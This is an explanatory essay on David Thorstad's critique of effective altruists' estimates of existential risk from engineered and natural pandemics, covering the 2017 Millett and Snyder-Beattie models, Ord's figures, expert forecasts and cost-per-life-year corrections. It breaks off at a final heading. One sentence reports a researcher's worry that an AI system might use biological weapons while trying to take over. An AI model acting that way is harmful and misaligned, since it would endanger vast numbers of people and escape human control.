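# David Thorstad's critique of biorisk estimates and of claims that AI helps bioweapons development

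## The estimates in dispute and how they were made

Leading effective altruists put the chance that biology causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It is a large funder of work on extreme pandemics, so these estimates affect where money goes. The top of the range matches the estimate of Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, finds no adequate support for figures of this size. He reports the range and examines Ord's reasoning in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (2023).

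Thorstad is an unusual critic because he shares much of the moral outlook of the people he criticises. He accepts, or is sympathetic to, consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes) and the rule of maximising expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. He is even sympathetic to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough good can outweigh a certain but modest one. Someone with these commitments can't dismiss human extinction just because it is unlikely. But he doubts that the risk is anywhere near as high as 1 in 30.

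"Exaggerating the risks" is Thorstad's series of posts about estimates of existential risk that he thinks are too high. Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change, Parts 6 to 8 cover a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and the posts on biology begin at Part 9. Thorstad writes that he had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the biological threat was, so he began by collecting a dozen reasons why many experts in biosecurity and public health doubt that the near-term risk of an existential catastrophe is high. These fill Parts 9 to 11. He then asks whether the published arguments for high risk overcome those doubts, examining a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in Part 12 and Ord's book in Part 13.

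### What the numbers measure

Biorisk is the risk of harm from natural, accidental or deliberate outbreaks, and most of it is not existential. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. COVID-19 fell far short of this. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, to cause extinction.

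A catastrophe that threatens civilisation may still fall far short of an existential one. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* in the early months of COVID-19 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. He guesses that a biological event starts to threaten civilisation when it kills about 10% of humanity. But he points out that a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 78 million alive, more than the whole human population of prehistoric times, and with far more knowledge to rebuild from. He doesn't treat recovery as certain. Still, a probability of "global catastrophe" can't stand in for a probability of existential catastrophe, and writers on the subject easily move between the two.

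### Three models from 2017

The most explicit attempt to quantify the extreme end of biorisk is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, published in *Health Security*. They concede at the outset that to end humanity, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, cures and countermeasures. Evolution may also work against the deadliest pathogens, they add, since more severe diseases often spread less well. But they also note that disease has wiped out some species, mostly amphibians, and that some Native American peoples lost between 86% and 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. They write that no existing disease combines the worst features of all the others, but that biotechnology might one day allow people to combine them.

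The record of deliberate attacks gives almost no direct evidence about the risk of extinction. The paper counts 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone. It therefore estimates the risk indirectly, in three ways.

Model 1 uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, where participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median answer for human extinction was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The model's range of 0.0005 to 0.02 comes from these two answers, so it doesn't express uncertainty about a single quantity. The survey has the advantage of addressing extinction risk directly, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves say that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable. Nobody corrected for who chose to respond or checked whether the respondents were calibrated,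 meaning that their stated probabilities tend to match how often things happen.

Model 2 begins with laboratory work on potentially pandemic pathogens, meaning agents that spread easily and cause severe disease. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, had estimated that an accident in such research in the United States has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global pandemic. The calculation then runs as follows:

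1. Double the figure, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accident.
2. Multiply by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research. The annual chance of a pandemic is now 0.016% to 0.8%.
3. Multiply by 1 in 10,000, the assumed chance that any such pandemic leads to existential catastrophe.

The result is between 1.6×10⁻⁸ and 8×10⁻⁷ per year, or 1.6×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁵ per century. Here the range reflects Gryphon's uncertainty about accidents. The last step, the figure of 1 in 10,000, is not based on data. The authors call it "somewhat arbitrary", though they regard it as an excessively conservative guess. The figure also covers cases where civilisation collapses for good, although elsewhere they use "existential risk" to mean total extinction.

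Model 3 extrapolates from past violence. Earlier researchers had found that deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, in which the probability that an event kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant estimated from the record. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, α is about 0.5, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. If the same rule holds for much deadlier attacks, the share that kill more than five billion people is (5×10⁹)^(−0.5), or about 0.000014. With one attack a year and a one in ten chance that so many deaths eventually lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4×10⁻⁶.

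The estimate for war uses α = 0.41 and a record of 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, about one every two years. With that α, roughly 0.0001 of wars would kill more than five billion people. The estimate assumes that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of those cases and that a tenth of those would end in extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 5×10⁻⁷ per year. Over a century, the estimated risk is 5×10⁻⁵ from war, the lower end of the model's range, and 1.4×10⁻⁴ from terrorism, the upper end.

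The power law has to be extrapolated from attacks that harmed thousands to an attack that kills billions, a factor of around a million. Lewis thinks the 2017 models may well underestimate the risk, but he calls this an extremely large leap because other factors may govern events of that size. The formula also treats every attack as killing at least one person, although nearly all the incidents behind the rate of one a year killed nobody. This assumption raises the estimate, even if the model is cautious in other ways.

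The table compares the results with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It omits the survey's estimate for natural pandemics, 1 in 2,000, which is five times Ord's figure for those.

| Basis of the estimate | Risk per century | As odds | Ord's 1 in 30 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 0.02 | 1 in 50 | 1.7 times |
| Laboratory research, high end | 8×10⁻⁵ | 1 in 12,500 | about 400 times |
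| Laboratory research, low end | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 1 in 625,000 | about 21,000 times |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 1 in 7,000 | about 240 times |
| Power law, war | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 in 20,000 | about 670 times |

Only the survey comes close to the figures that leading effective altruists give. Much of the gap depends on how likely a terrible pandemic is to kill everyone. In the fuller results that Lewis reproduces, the survey's participants gave a 10% chance to an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people and a 2% chance to one that causes extinction. Dividing medians of separate answers is not strictly valid, but these figures suggest that participants expected about one in five such disasters to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the same comparison gives one in a hundred. Model 2 uses 1 in 10,000, although it applies that to any global pandemic from a laboratory, not only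 to those with at least a billion deaths. No historical data settle which of these figures is right.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their results as initial guesses that could be many orders of magnitude off, useful mainly for comparing the value of different kinds of biosecurity spending. They recommend more research before anyone commits large sums on unreliable evidence. But they deny that the uncertainty is reassuring. If a model yields a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a hundred, the overall probability is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's estimate. The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves open how much weight the higher-risk alternative deserves, and a sceptic can reply that 1% is far too much.

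The authors also acknowledge that their two models with lower estimates draw on the past. These models therefore omit what the authors regard as the main source of future risk, technology that could put advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people. The authors left it out because including it would have meant relying on qualitative arguments that are far more contentious.

### Ord's reasoning

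Ord relies on those same qualitative arguments. His figures are judgements reached by weighing several considerations, and he warns readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude. Axios reported in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that he puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 this century. His estimate for engineered pandemics is therefore about a fifth of the total.

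In the passages Thorstad quotes, Ord is fairly reassuring about natural pandemics. He observes that the great plagues killed 25 to 50 percent of people in whole regions, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. From the fossil record and the long survival of humanity and similar species, he infers a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century. Denser and better connected populations have since raised the risk, while far better medicine has lowered it. The risk would have to have grown at least twentyfold to reach 1% per century, which he thinks unlikely. Most of his 1 in 10,000 estimate is therefore the chance of permanent collapse rather than direct extinction.

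His case about engineered pandemics begins with the speed of progress in biotechnology. The cost of sequencing a genome, for example, fell by a factor of 10,000 between 2007 and the time he was writing. As techniques get cheaper, the number of people who can use them grows, perhaps by a factor of thousands or millions. People who want to destroy humanity are extremely rare, but a large enough group may contain some. If, to use invented numbers, one person in ten million had such a wish, a thousand specialists who knew a technique would almost certainly include no one who did, but a hundred million people with access to it would include about ten.

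Ord's example of a group with the motive to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with chemical weapons and failed in its attempt at a biological one. Thorstad disputes that the cult had this aim. Ord also worries about states. The Soviet Union at one point employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Ord knows of no evidence that any state has tried to build a weapon that would threaten everyone, but he thinks deterrence could lead one to try. He adds that pathogens have escaped from laboratories by accident, and that if deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, we can learn little about the worst case from a short and fairly mild history.

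The argument about numbers of people is plausible in claiming that if a dangerous ability spreads widely, someone will eventually misuse it. But the 1 in 30 figure also requires the premise that this ability will be enough to end humanity, not just to cause a serious outbreak. Thorstad challenges that premise most forcefully.

In his lecture *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord says that COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions and preparedness but also spurred innovation in vaccines.

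### Why the past may be a poor guide

Biological weapons have killed few people by the standards of war or ordinary disease, which seems to count against a high estimate of the risk. Lewis gives the most careful account of why this may matter little. Humanity has survived natural pandemics for some 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if the danger per century were large. There is no comparable record for engineered pathogens. The capacity to make them is recent and still growing, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence about the decades to come. Natural history may also understate what is possible. Evolution favours traits that help a pathogen reproduce, not those that do the most harm to people, so someone who deliberately looked for harm might find pathogens that evolution was never likely to produce.

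Lewis also expects the source of the danger to shift. At first only the most capable actors, mainly states, can exploit a new technique. Later the many more groups that are smaller and less skilled can use it too. A count of past attacks by poorly equipped groups would miss both stages.

Lewis puts the chance of a global biological catastrophe of human origin this century at "around the 1% mark or greater", referring to events on the scale of a tenth of humanity dead. This estimate is not directly comparable to the similar figure at the bottom of Thorstad's range, because it includes disasters that are not existential, which Lewis says seem to make up most of the risk. His figure for existential catastrophe alone would have to be lower, perhaps much lower. He also acknowledges substantial scepticism among experts about events of even this size.

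Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, gave a higher estimate in a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, as head of the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1% to 3%, then described the same figure as a chance of extinction. His estimate is about 70 to 200 times the highest result from the paper's two historical models, which didn't rely on a survey.

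Snyder-Beattie's reasons resemble Lewis's, but he puts more emphasis on states. Soviet scientists did alarming work with the technology of the 1980s, and a programme today would have forty more years of biology to draw on. He grants that a contagious weapon could rebound on whoever released it, and calls this a strong argument against its use, but notes that the Soviet programme invested heavily in contagious agents anyway. He thinks weapons programmes acquire bureaucratic interests and drift away from sensible strategy. He also concedes that laboratory work is difficult, that terrorist groups typically lack very talented scientists, and that a biological weapon makes a poor deterrent because its owner can't reliably test it. He is fairly optimistic about defence, because walls and filters stop pathogens of every kind.

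## Thorstad's case that the estimates lack support, and the replies

Thorstad offers no rival calculation of the risk. His argument is about who has to prove what, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Most experts are deeply sceptical that existential biorisk is anywhere near as high as Ord thinks, and there are at least a dozen reasons to share their doubts.
2. People who give high estimates therefore need especially strong and detailed arguments.
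3. Neither the 2017 paper nor *The Precipice* contains such arguments.
4. So nobody should accept the high estimates yet.

His slogan for this is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. His series title, "Exaggerating the risks", goes further than step 4, because an unsupported estimate might still be correct.

### What experts think

The claim about experts drew sharp objections when Vasco Grilo, who also thinks that effective altruists have often exaggerated the risks, reposted Part 13 on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments on Thorstad's post, a reader called ClimateDoc reported that Part 10 of the series cited two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Thorstad replied that he took the claim to be uncontroversial and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to back him up. Laas has a doctorate in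 gene technology and sat for 13 years on the biological advisory board of an EU member state. He had already written that he couldn't see the risk getting near 1% by 2100 unless laboratories spread dangerous agents unnecessarily. Laas is a qualified sceptic, but his view isn't evidence of what most experts think.

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives somewhat better evidence. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in the near future. A commenter, JWS, complained that Thorstad had mentioned that the superforecasters cut their median estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament, but not that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. Ord's 3.3% is only about three times the specialists' figure, and it also includes the risk of permanent collapse,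 so it is hard to call the specialists deeply sceptical. However, Grilo noted that about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, so they may not be typical of their field.

Thorstad thinks such forecasts deserve little weight in any case. When Pierson and Gibert asked him about some of them in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast Bio(un)ethical, he said that individual answers vary widely and that averaging them pushes the result up when the true figure is tiny. He added that forecasters have proved themselves on questions about the next six months to two years, which is no evidence that they can foresee the end of humanity. His point about averaging has less force against these figures because they are medians, which a few very high answers barely move. His point about track records is good, but it applies to the superforecasters' 0.01% as much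 as to the specialists' 1%.

A little evidence supports trusting the group with the lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial more accurately than experts did, and that virologists overestimated the participants' success the most. But predicting the results of one trial is very different from predicting extinction.

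Experts can also take large outbreaks seriously without believing in existential ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about one in five over 75 years if the rate stays constant. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* had decades of laboratory experience and considered biological weapons difficult to make. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, it is relatively uncommon for people in the field to work specifically on catastrophic risks, so many may never have studied the extreme cases.

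Thorstad can fairly say that many experts reject Ord's figure, but he hasn't established that most do. His argument could still hold with the weaker premise if the reasons for doubt are good enough.

### The record of natural disease

Several of Thorstad's reasons come from history. Like Ord, he concludes that civilisation held up surprisingly well in the great pandemics of the past. He also draws on the fossil record, and knows of only one mammal species confirmed to have died out from disease, a rat on remote Christmas Island. He told Pierson and Gibert that humans are far more numerous and widespread than that rat was, and can make vaccines or sit out a pandemic in a submarine. But the true number of such extinctions may be higher, because few extinctions leave enough evidence to identify disease as the cause.

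The response to COVID-19 is a more recent example of resilience. Thorstad cites an estimate that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may have cut cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and he credits vaccines with ending the pandemic. A future attacker might design a pathogen to get around vaccines and treatments, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect, but keeping people apart is harder to get around. Snyder-Beattie now takes a similar view, writing in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* that people could rely on basic social distancing to survive a disease that spreads only from person to person. This makes extinction less likely, but it is less reassuring about collapse, since a society could still fail if all its workers stayed at home.

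Thorstad also thinks that Ord gives no argument for his much smaller estimate of the risk from natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000. Ord says that most of this risk comes from permanent collapse, which he needs to show but doesn't. Thorstad adds that nobody believes 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe.

Steven Byrnes replied that this is the wrong comparison, because COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected and the worry is about much deadlier diseases. He suggested imagining 10,000 different natural pandemics and asking how many would kill over 50% or 90% of those infected, and what would happen then. Grilo agreed that these are the right questions, but he read Thorstad as saying that Ord hadn't addressed them. The comparison is also flawed because Ord's figure covers a whole century, so the matching thought experiment would re-run 10,000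 centuries, each with all its pandemics. Byrnes's objection defeats the analogy with COVID-19, but he admits that he doesn't know the answers to his questions, so Ord's figure still lacks a supporting argument.

Earlier analyses reasoned informally that very large natural pandemics must be rare because the historical record contains almost none. David Manheim argues that this overlooks selection bias, since humans can only look back on a past that they survived. He says it also overlooks changes over time in the underlying causes of pandemics. He concludes that the probability is more uncertain than the record suggests, but not that it is high. Even so, his argument weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for doubt, along with Ord's claim that the fossil record makes a strong case against a high natural extinction risk.

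### Weapons programmes and laboratories

Thorstad accuses Ord of citing only the frightening facts about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ord reports its thousands of scientists, vast stockpiles and lethal accidents, but says nothing about how far it fell short of its goals. Thorstad quotes a leading expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle, given the weapons the Soviet Union already had.

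A commenter called Larks was unsure how much to conclude from this, because the most dangerous work would presumably have been the most secret. The expert had also warned that the full extent of the programme is unknown. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that even at one giant Soviet institute, many people believed they were protecting the public from disease and had no idea they worked for a weapons programme.

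Battlefield usefulness is also an odd test of catastrophic potential, because an army wants a weapon it can aim and control, and a contagious disease might not qualify because it would spread everywhere. The Soviet case does show that a large budget and thousands of scientists don't quickly produce a successful weapon. The wider record is similar. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used biological weapons or may have done so. The deadliest attack in the data they use to gauge severity caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

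Ord suggests that deterrence could push a state to build something far worse. Thorstad objects that nuclear weapons already give states a much more targeted deterrent, and that one sentence is too little support for such a claim. Snyder-Beattie has since given a different reason to worry about states. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, he rates deliberate use of a catastrophic weapon as about as unlikely as deliberate use of nuclear weapons, and attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. He therefore doesn't have to explain why a government would use such a weapon, but he still has to show that a government could and would make one.

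Accidents in civilian research raise a similar question of scale. In 2014 the US government commissioned a review of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. According to Thorstad, the review does not mention existential risk in its thousand pages, and the largest death toll it models is 80 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that figure is for outbreaks of unmodified viruses, and report that other researchers put the toll from a modified one at up to a billion. A billion deaths would be more than a tenth of humanity, the level at which Lewis thinks civilisation starts to be in danger, but most people would survive. Since the government asked for a study of only one kind of research, the fact that the review doesn't mention extinction is weak evidence that its authors had ruled it out.

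### Terrorists and the aims of Aum Shinrikyo

On terrorism, Thorstad relies on two groups of academics. David Sarpong and colleagues criticised alarmist headlines about amateur biology. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues listed several "myths", including that terrorists want biological weapons to kill huge numbers of people. Jefferson's group expected a real attack to involve a poor strain and crude delivery, and to cause far fewer casualties than in the popular scenarios.

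Laas made the related point in the comments that an outbreak would stay local unless the attacker had a large and sophisticated system for releasing the pathogen. Jeff Kaufman replied that a disease that spreads between people doesn't need a large initial release. His reply addresses delivery but assumes that the attacker already has a suitable pathogen, which Thorstad doubts.

Snyder-Beattie agrees that past bioterrorism has been rare and weak, but he attributes this mostly to limits on technology. He believes that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Forecasts depend on why attacks have been rare and weak. If attackers have lacked the ability, cheaper technology will remove that protection, but if hardly anyone has wanted to kill on such a scale, much of the protection will remain. Snyder-Beattie says his breakdown of risk by type of actor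 relies on "vibes and heuristics", so it can't settle which explanation is right.

The best-known evidence about motive is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Ord cites. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also write that it pursued biological weapons expressly to cause extinction. Thorstad denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity, and he thinks the research is so clear on this that he finds it hard to understand why Ord repeats the claim. JWS, who criticizes Thorstad elsewhere, thinks he succeeded in casting doubt on this example.

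If Thorstad is right, Ord loses his best example, though the general point about motive doesn't depend on one cult. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also mention an environmental group that called for human extinction and another that hoped to protect nature by killing most people, though neither had the means. Thorstad's more damaging reply is that even if Aum did want to destroy humanity, Ord needs to show that advances in biotechnology will give such a group the ability. Ord ends his discussion by asking what will happen once enough people can create a global pandemic, and Thorstad answers that "questions are not arguments".

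### The 2017 paper and future technology

Thorstad concludes that many estimates in the 2017 paper are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that its authors give little credible support even for these. The first conclusion is plainly true of the two models that don't rely on a survey, but not of the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics, which lies within the range that Thorstad disputes. The second is hard to deny, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie openly describe their guesswork.

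These two conclusions conflict, though, because the worse the models are, the less their low results count against Ord. Thorstad can fairly say that nobody should cite the models in support of 1 in 30. He can say the same about Ord's appeal to power laws, because even the most favourable published power-law estimate is hundreds of times smaller than 1 in 30.

Those models leave out future technology, and Byrnes's main complaint was that Thorstad's evidence does too. Ord's estimate runs to 2100. Amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and a weapons programme in 2085 would have little in common with one in 1985. Byrnes wrote that no study could offer empirical support for a claim about 2085, because 2085 hasn't happened yet.

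Grilo recalled that Thorstad accepts this, but wants further argument before anyone adopts a figure as high as Ord's. Grilo also thought data could still help, since researchers could, for example, check how the number of laboratory accidents has changed as the cost of sequencing DNA has fallen, and project the trend forward. He expected vaccines and protective equipment to improve along with the threats. He guessed that the risk would rise overall, but called the way Ord reached 3% "very ad hoc and opaque".

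Byrnes is right that a lack of data from the future can't count against a forecast, but it also gives no reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 3,000. To choose between them, someone would have to argue that attackers will gain more from new technology than defenders will, and by enough to threaten everyone.

### Arguments that nobody can publish

People who work on extreme biorisk often say they can't give such an argument in public because of information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Snyder-Beattie writes that assumptions about how dangerous a pathogen could be, or how well medicine would work against it, have proved wrong in numerous cases that he won't describe publicly. For the same reason, the organisers of the 2022 tournament left the questions about extinction from pathogens out of its main part and asked participants to answer them with numbers and no written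 explanations.

Thorstad has met this reply in person. He told Pierson and Gibert that he asked a very high-ranking effective altruist why they didn't take their concerns to the CIA, and got no response. His question is reasonable, because secrecy would keep a bad argument out of the literature as well as a good one, and an outsider can't tell which it is. An independent review by people with security clearance could help to distinguish them without publishing anything dangerous.

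Snyder-Beattie has started to make the parts of the case that can be stated in general terms. He writes that as he learned more over the years, he came to think biological threats are unlikely to cause human extinction directly, even in exotic cases. He now thinks most existential biorisk probably comes from indirect routes, some of which he finds harder to rule out. A disease might kill so many people that survivors could never rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system might use biological weapons while trying to take over. So a co-author of the 2017 paper, who has access to any evidence withheld from the public, has moved towards Thorstad's view of direct extinction. But part of his case for the remaining risk now depends on a separate argument about AI takeover, which Thorstad also rejects.

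### Unsupported or too high?

The commenter calebp, who was sympathetic to the overall view, complained that Thorstad calls Ord's estimate extremely high without justifying that description or giving his own estimate. He wrote that it would be better for Thorstad to say that Ord's figure is far above Thorstad's own prior (the probability he assigns before considering the evidence) and that he hasn't seen enough evidence to move that far from it. JoshuaBlake replied that Thorstad had said much the same thing, and calebp conceded that the post was more reasonable than he had first thought.

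How much evidence a person needs to reach 1 in 30 depends heavily on their prior. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's prior odds by a factor that measures how strongly it favours the claim. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 needs a factor of only about 3.4 to reach 1 in 30, which a few plausible considerations might supply. The factor needed is about 34 from 1 in 1,000 and about 34,000 from 1 in a million. Ord's general points about spreading technology and rare but dangerous people might be enough for someone who starts at 1 in 100, but would be far too weak for someone who starts at 1 in a million.

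Thorstad accepts this diagnosis. He said that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible, and that all of his disagreement with effective altruists about such claims is about priors. He said they usually agree within an hour of talking that there isn't much evidence, and then disagree about what to do next. He has grounds for a low prior, since many species last for millions of years and diseases almost never wipe out a mammal species. But these facts are about natural causes, so they support a low prior for a natural pandemic much better than for an engineered one, and engineered pandemics account for nearly all of the pandemic risk Ord estimates.

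Thorstad also points out that researchers who looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change concluded that none was likely to end humanity. Effective altruists now place most of the risk in engineered pandemics and AI, where evidence is scarce. Thorstad grants that if the total risk is high, it must come from sources like these. But without independent evidence that the total is high, he thinks people should be more doubtful about these risks because the earlier ones turned out to be low.

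This is a fair warning about a community's habits of prediction, but it proves less about biology, because the rarity of large asteroid impacts doesn't affect what someone could build in a laboratory. Pierson made a related objection, that a person in 1750 who correctly predicted Moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and had little evidence. She granted that thousands of equally extraordinary predictions would have been false. Thorstad answered that a true one is hard to recognise even when someone comes across it, and that many people mistake false ones for true. That is a good reason not to rely on 1 in 30, and an equally good reason not to be confident in a figure thousands of times smaller.

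## Whether reducing biorisk is still worth the money

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded in their 2017 paper that biosecurity is good value for money even if extinction is very unlikely, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In his second argument, from *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that their risk figures are right. He still thinks they overstated the benefit of reducing the risk, often by a factor of a thousand or more.

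### The 2017 calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a programme to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. Working from World Bank figures, they put the cost of a century of protection at about $250 billion. The World Bank thought such measures would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a cut of only 1% in existential biorisk, because they expected attackers to design around medicine. Their formula is:

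cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the $250 billion cost. N is the number of existential biological catastrophes expected per century, taken from the three models. L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction in risk. For L, they assumed ten billion people living on Earth for somewhat over a million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ life-years.

In Model 3, which extrapolates from past wars and terrorism, N lies between 5×10⁻⁵ and 1.4×10⁻⁴. With the higher value, the programme saves an expected 1.4×10¹⁰ life-years at about $18 each. With the lower value, each life-year costs $50.

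Thorstad miscopies the survey's risk range in the Model 1 results. He gives it as 0.005 to 0.02, but the range in the 2017 paper starts at 0.0005. His figures would give a cost of $0.125 to $0.50 per life-year, yet he prints the upper cost as $5.00, which is correct for 0.0005. He then uses 0.005 in his own corrections, which makes the high end of his Model 1 costs ten times too low and works against his argument.

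Joshua Blake raised a different objection, which Thorstad mentions but sets aside. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N and L separately and multiplied them, which is legitimate only if the two are independent. They aren't, because a more dangerous future is also likely to be shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be safe (N = 0.0001, with 10,000 centuries ahead) or dangerous (N = 0.01, with 100 centuries ahead). N times the length of the future is 1 in both cases, so its average is 1. Multiplying the average N by the average length instead gives about 25.

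### Adding the other risks

Thorstad makes the length of the future depend on the risk. His main objection to the 2017 calculation is that it ignores background risk, which is all the existential risk that remains after someone reduces one particular risk. For example, if humanity avoids extinction in a pandemic, a nuclear war could still wipe it out.

Thorstad assumes that the total existential risk per century, r, stays constant and that each century humanity survives contains 10¹² life-years. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. Multiplying each century's chance by 10¹² and adding the results gives an expected future of about 10¹² × (1 − r)/r life-years. If r is 20%, that is four centuries' worth, compared with the 10,000 centuries' worth that Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted.

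Now suppose a programme cuts biorisk by 1% in every century, so that the total falls from r to r − 0.01b. The difference between the two expected futures is:

life-years gained = 10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

If r is 20%, this raises the cost for Model 3 to between $7,100 and $20,000 per life-year. If r is 1%, the cost stays at $18 to $50 because 1/r² happens to equal 10,000, the number of centuries in the original sum.

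Thorstad's other correction is that nobody alive today can do much about risks a thousand centuries away. If the programme cuts biorisk in this century alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by 0.01b. Survivors can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, so:

life-years gained = 10¹² × 0.01b / r

With b = 1.4×10⁻⁴ and r = 0.2, spending $250 billion gains 7 million life-years, at a cost of about $36,000 per life-year. With b = 5×10⁻⁵, the cost is $100,000 per life-year. The table gives the results for all three models, using the 2017 paper's range for Model 1.

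| Source of the risk figure | Cost per life-year in 2017 | Corrected, total risk 1% | Corrected, total risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (Model 1) | $0.125 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research (Model 2) | $31 to $1,600 | $3,000 to $150,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws (Model 3) | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's table has $13 where this one has $25. He says in a note that he capped b at 1%, because a biological risk of 2% can't be part of a total risk of 1%. But $13 is what the formula gives for 2%, without the cap.

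The one-century version is the fairer test of the 2017 paper. The paper's $250 billion pays for one century of protection, so a programme that cut the risk in every century would presumably need the money again each time. Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out the risks humanity would face after that century. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is a disagreement about the facts, not a mistake in moral mathematics, and that seems right, because both sides add up expected life-years in the same way. But including those later risks changes the answer by a factor of 2,000 if r is 20%.

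### Compared with what?

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or $100 per life-year if the person lives another fifty years. Thorstad uses a benchmark of $50 to $200 per life-year, and only part of the Model 1 range at 1% total risk meets it. The programme does better by the standards of rich countries, where health services typically accept costs under $100,000 per year of healthy life, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The corrected Model 3 estimate would fall below that threshold.

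They had noticed how much their result depended on benefits in the distant future. When they discounted future benefits by 1% a year, the cost in Model 3 rose to between $110,000 and $310,000, and they conceded that ordinary healthcare would then be better value for money. A constant risk of extinction has a similar effect to a discount rate, because it makes humanity less likely to survive to each later century.

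Thorstad's most damaging figures also combine two views that few people hold together. The $35,000 to $100,000 range is based on the cautious power-law model's estimate of biorisk and on estimates of total risk from people who are pessimistic about every kind of risk. If risk is constant, the one-century formula simplifies to $25 per life-year divided by biology's share of the total risk. Ord's estimates make engineered pandemics a fifth of the total, which gives $125 per life-year. The 2008 survey, with 2% for engineered pandemics and 19% for all causes, gives about $240. So on the pessimists' numbers, biosecurity costs about as much per life-year as the best charities, or a little more, though still far more than the twelve cents at the optimistic end of the 2017 paper.

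### If the danger passes

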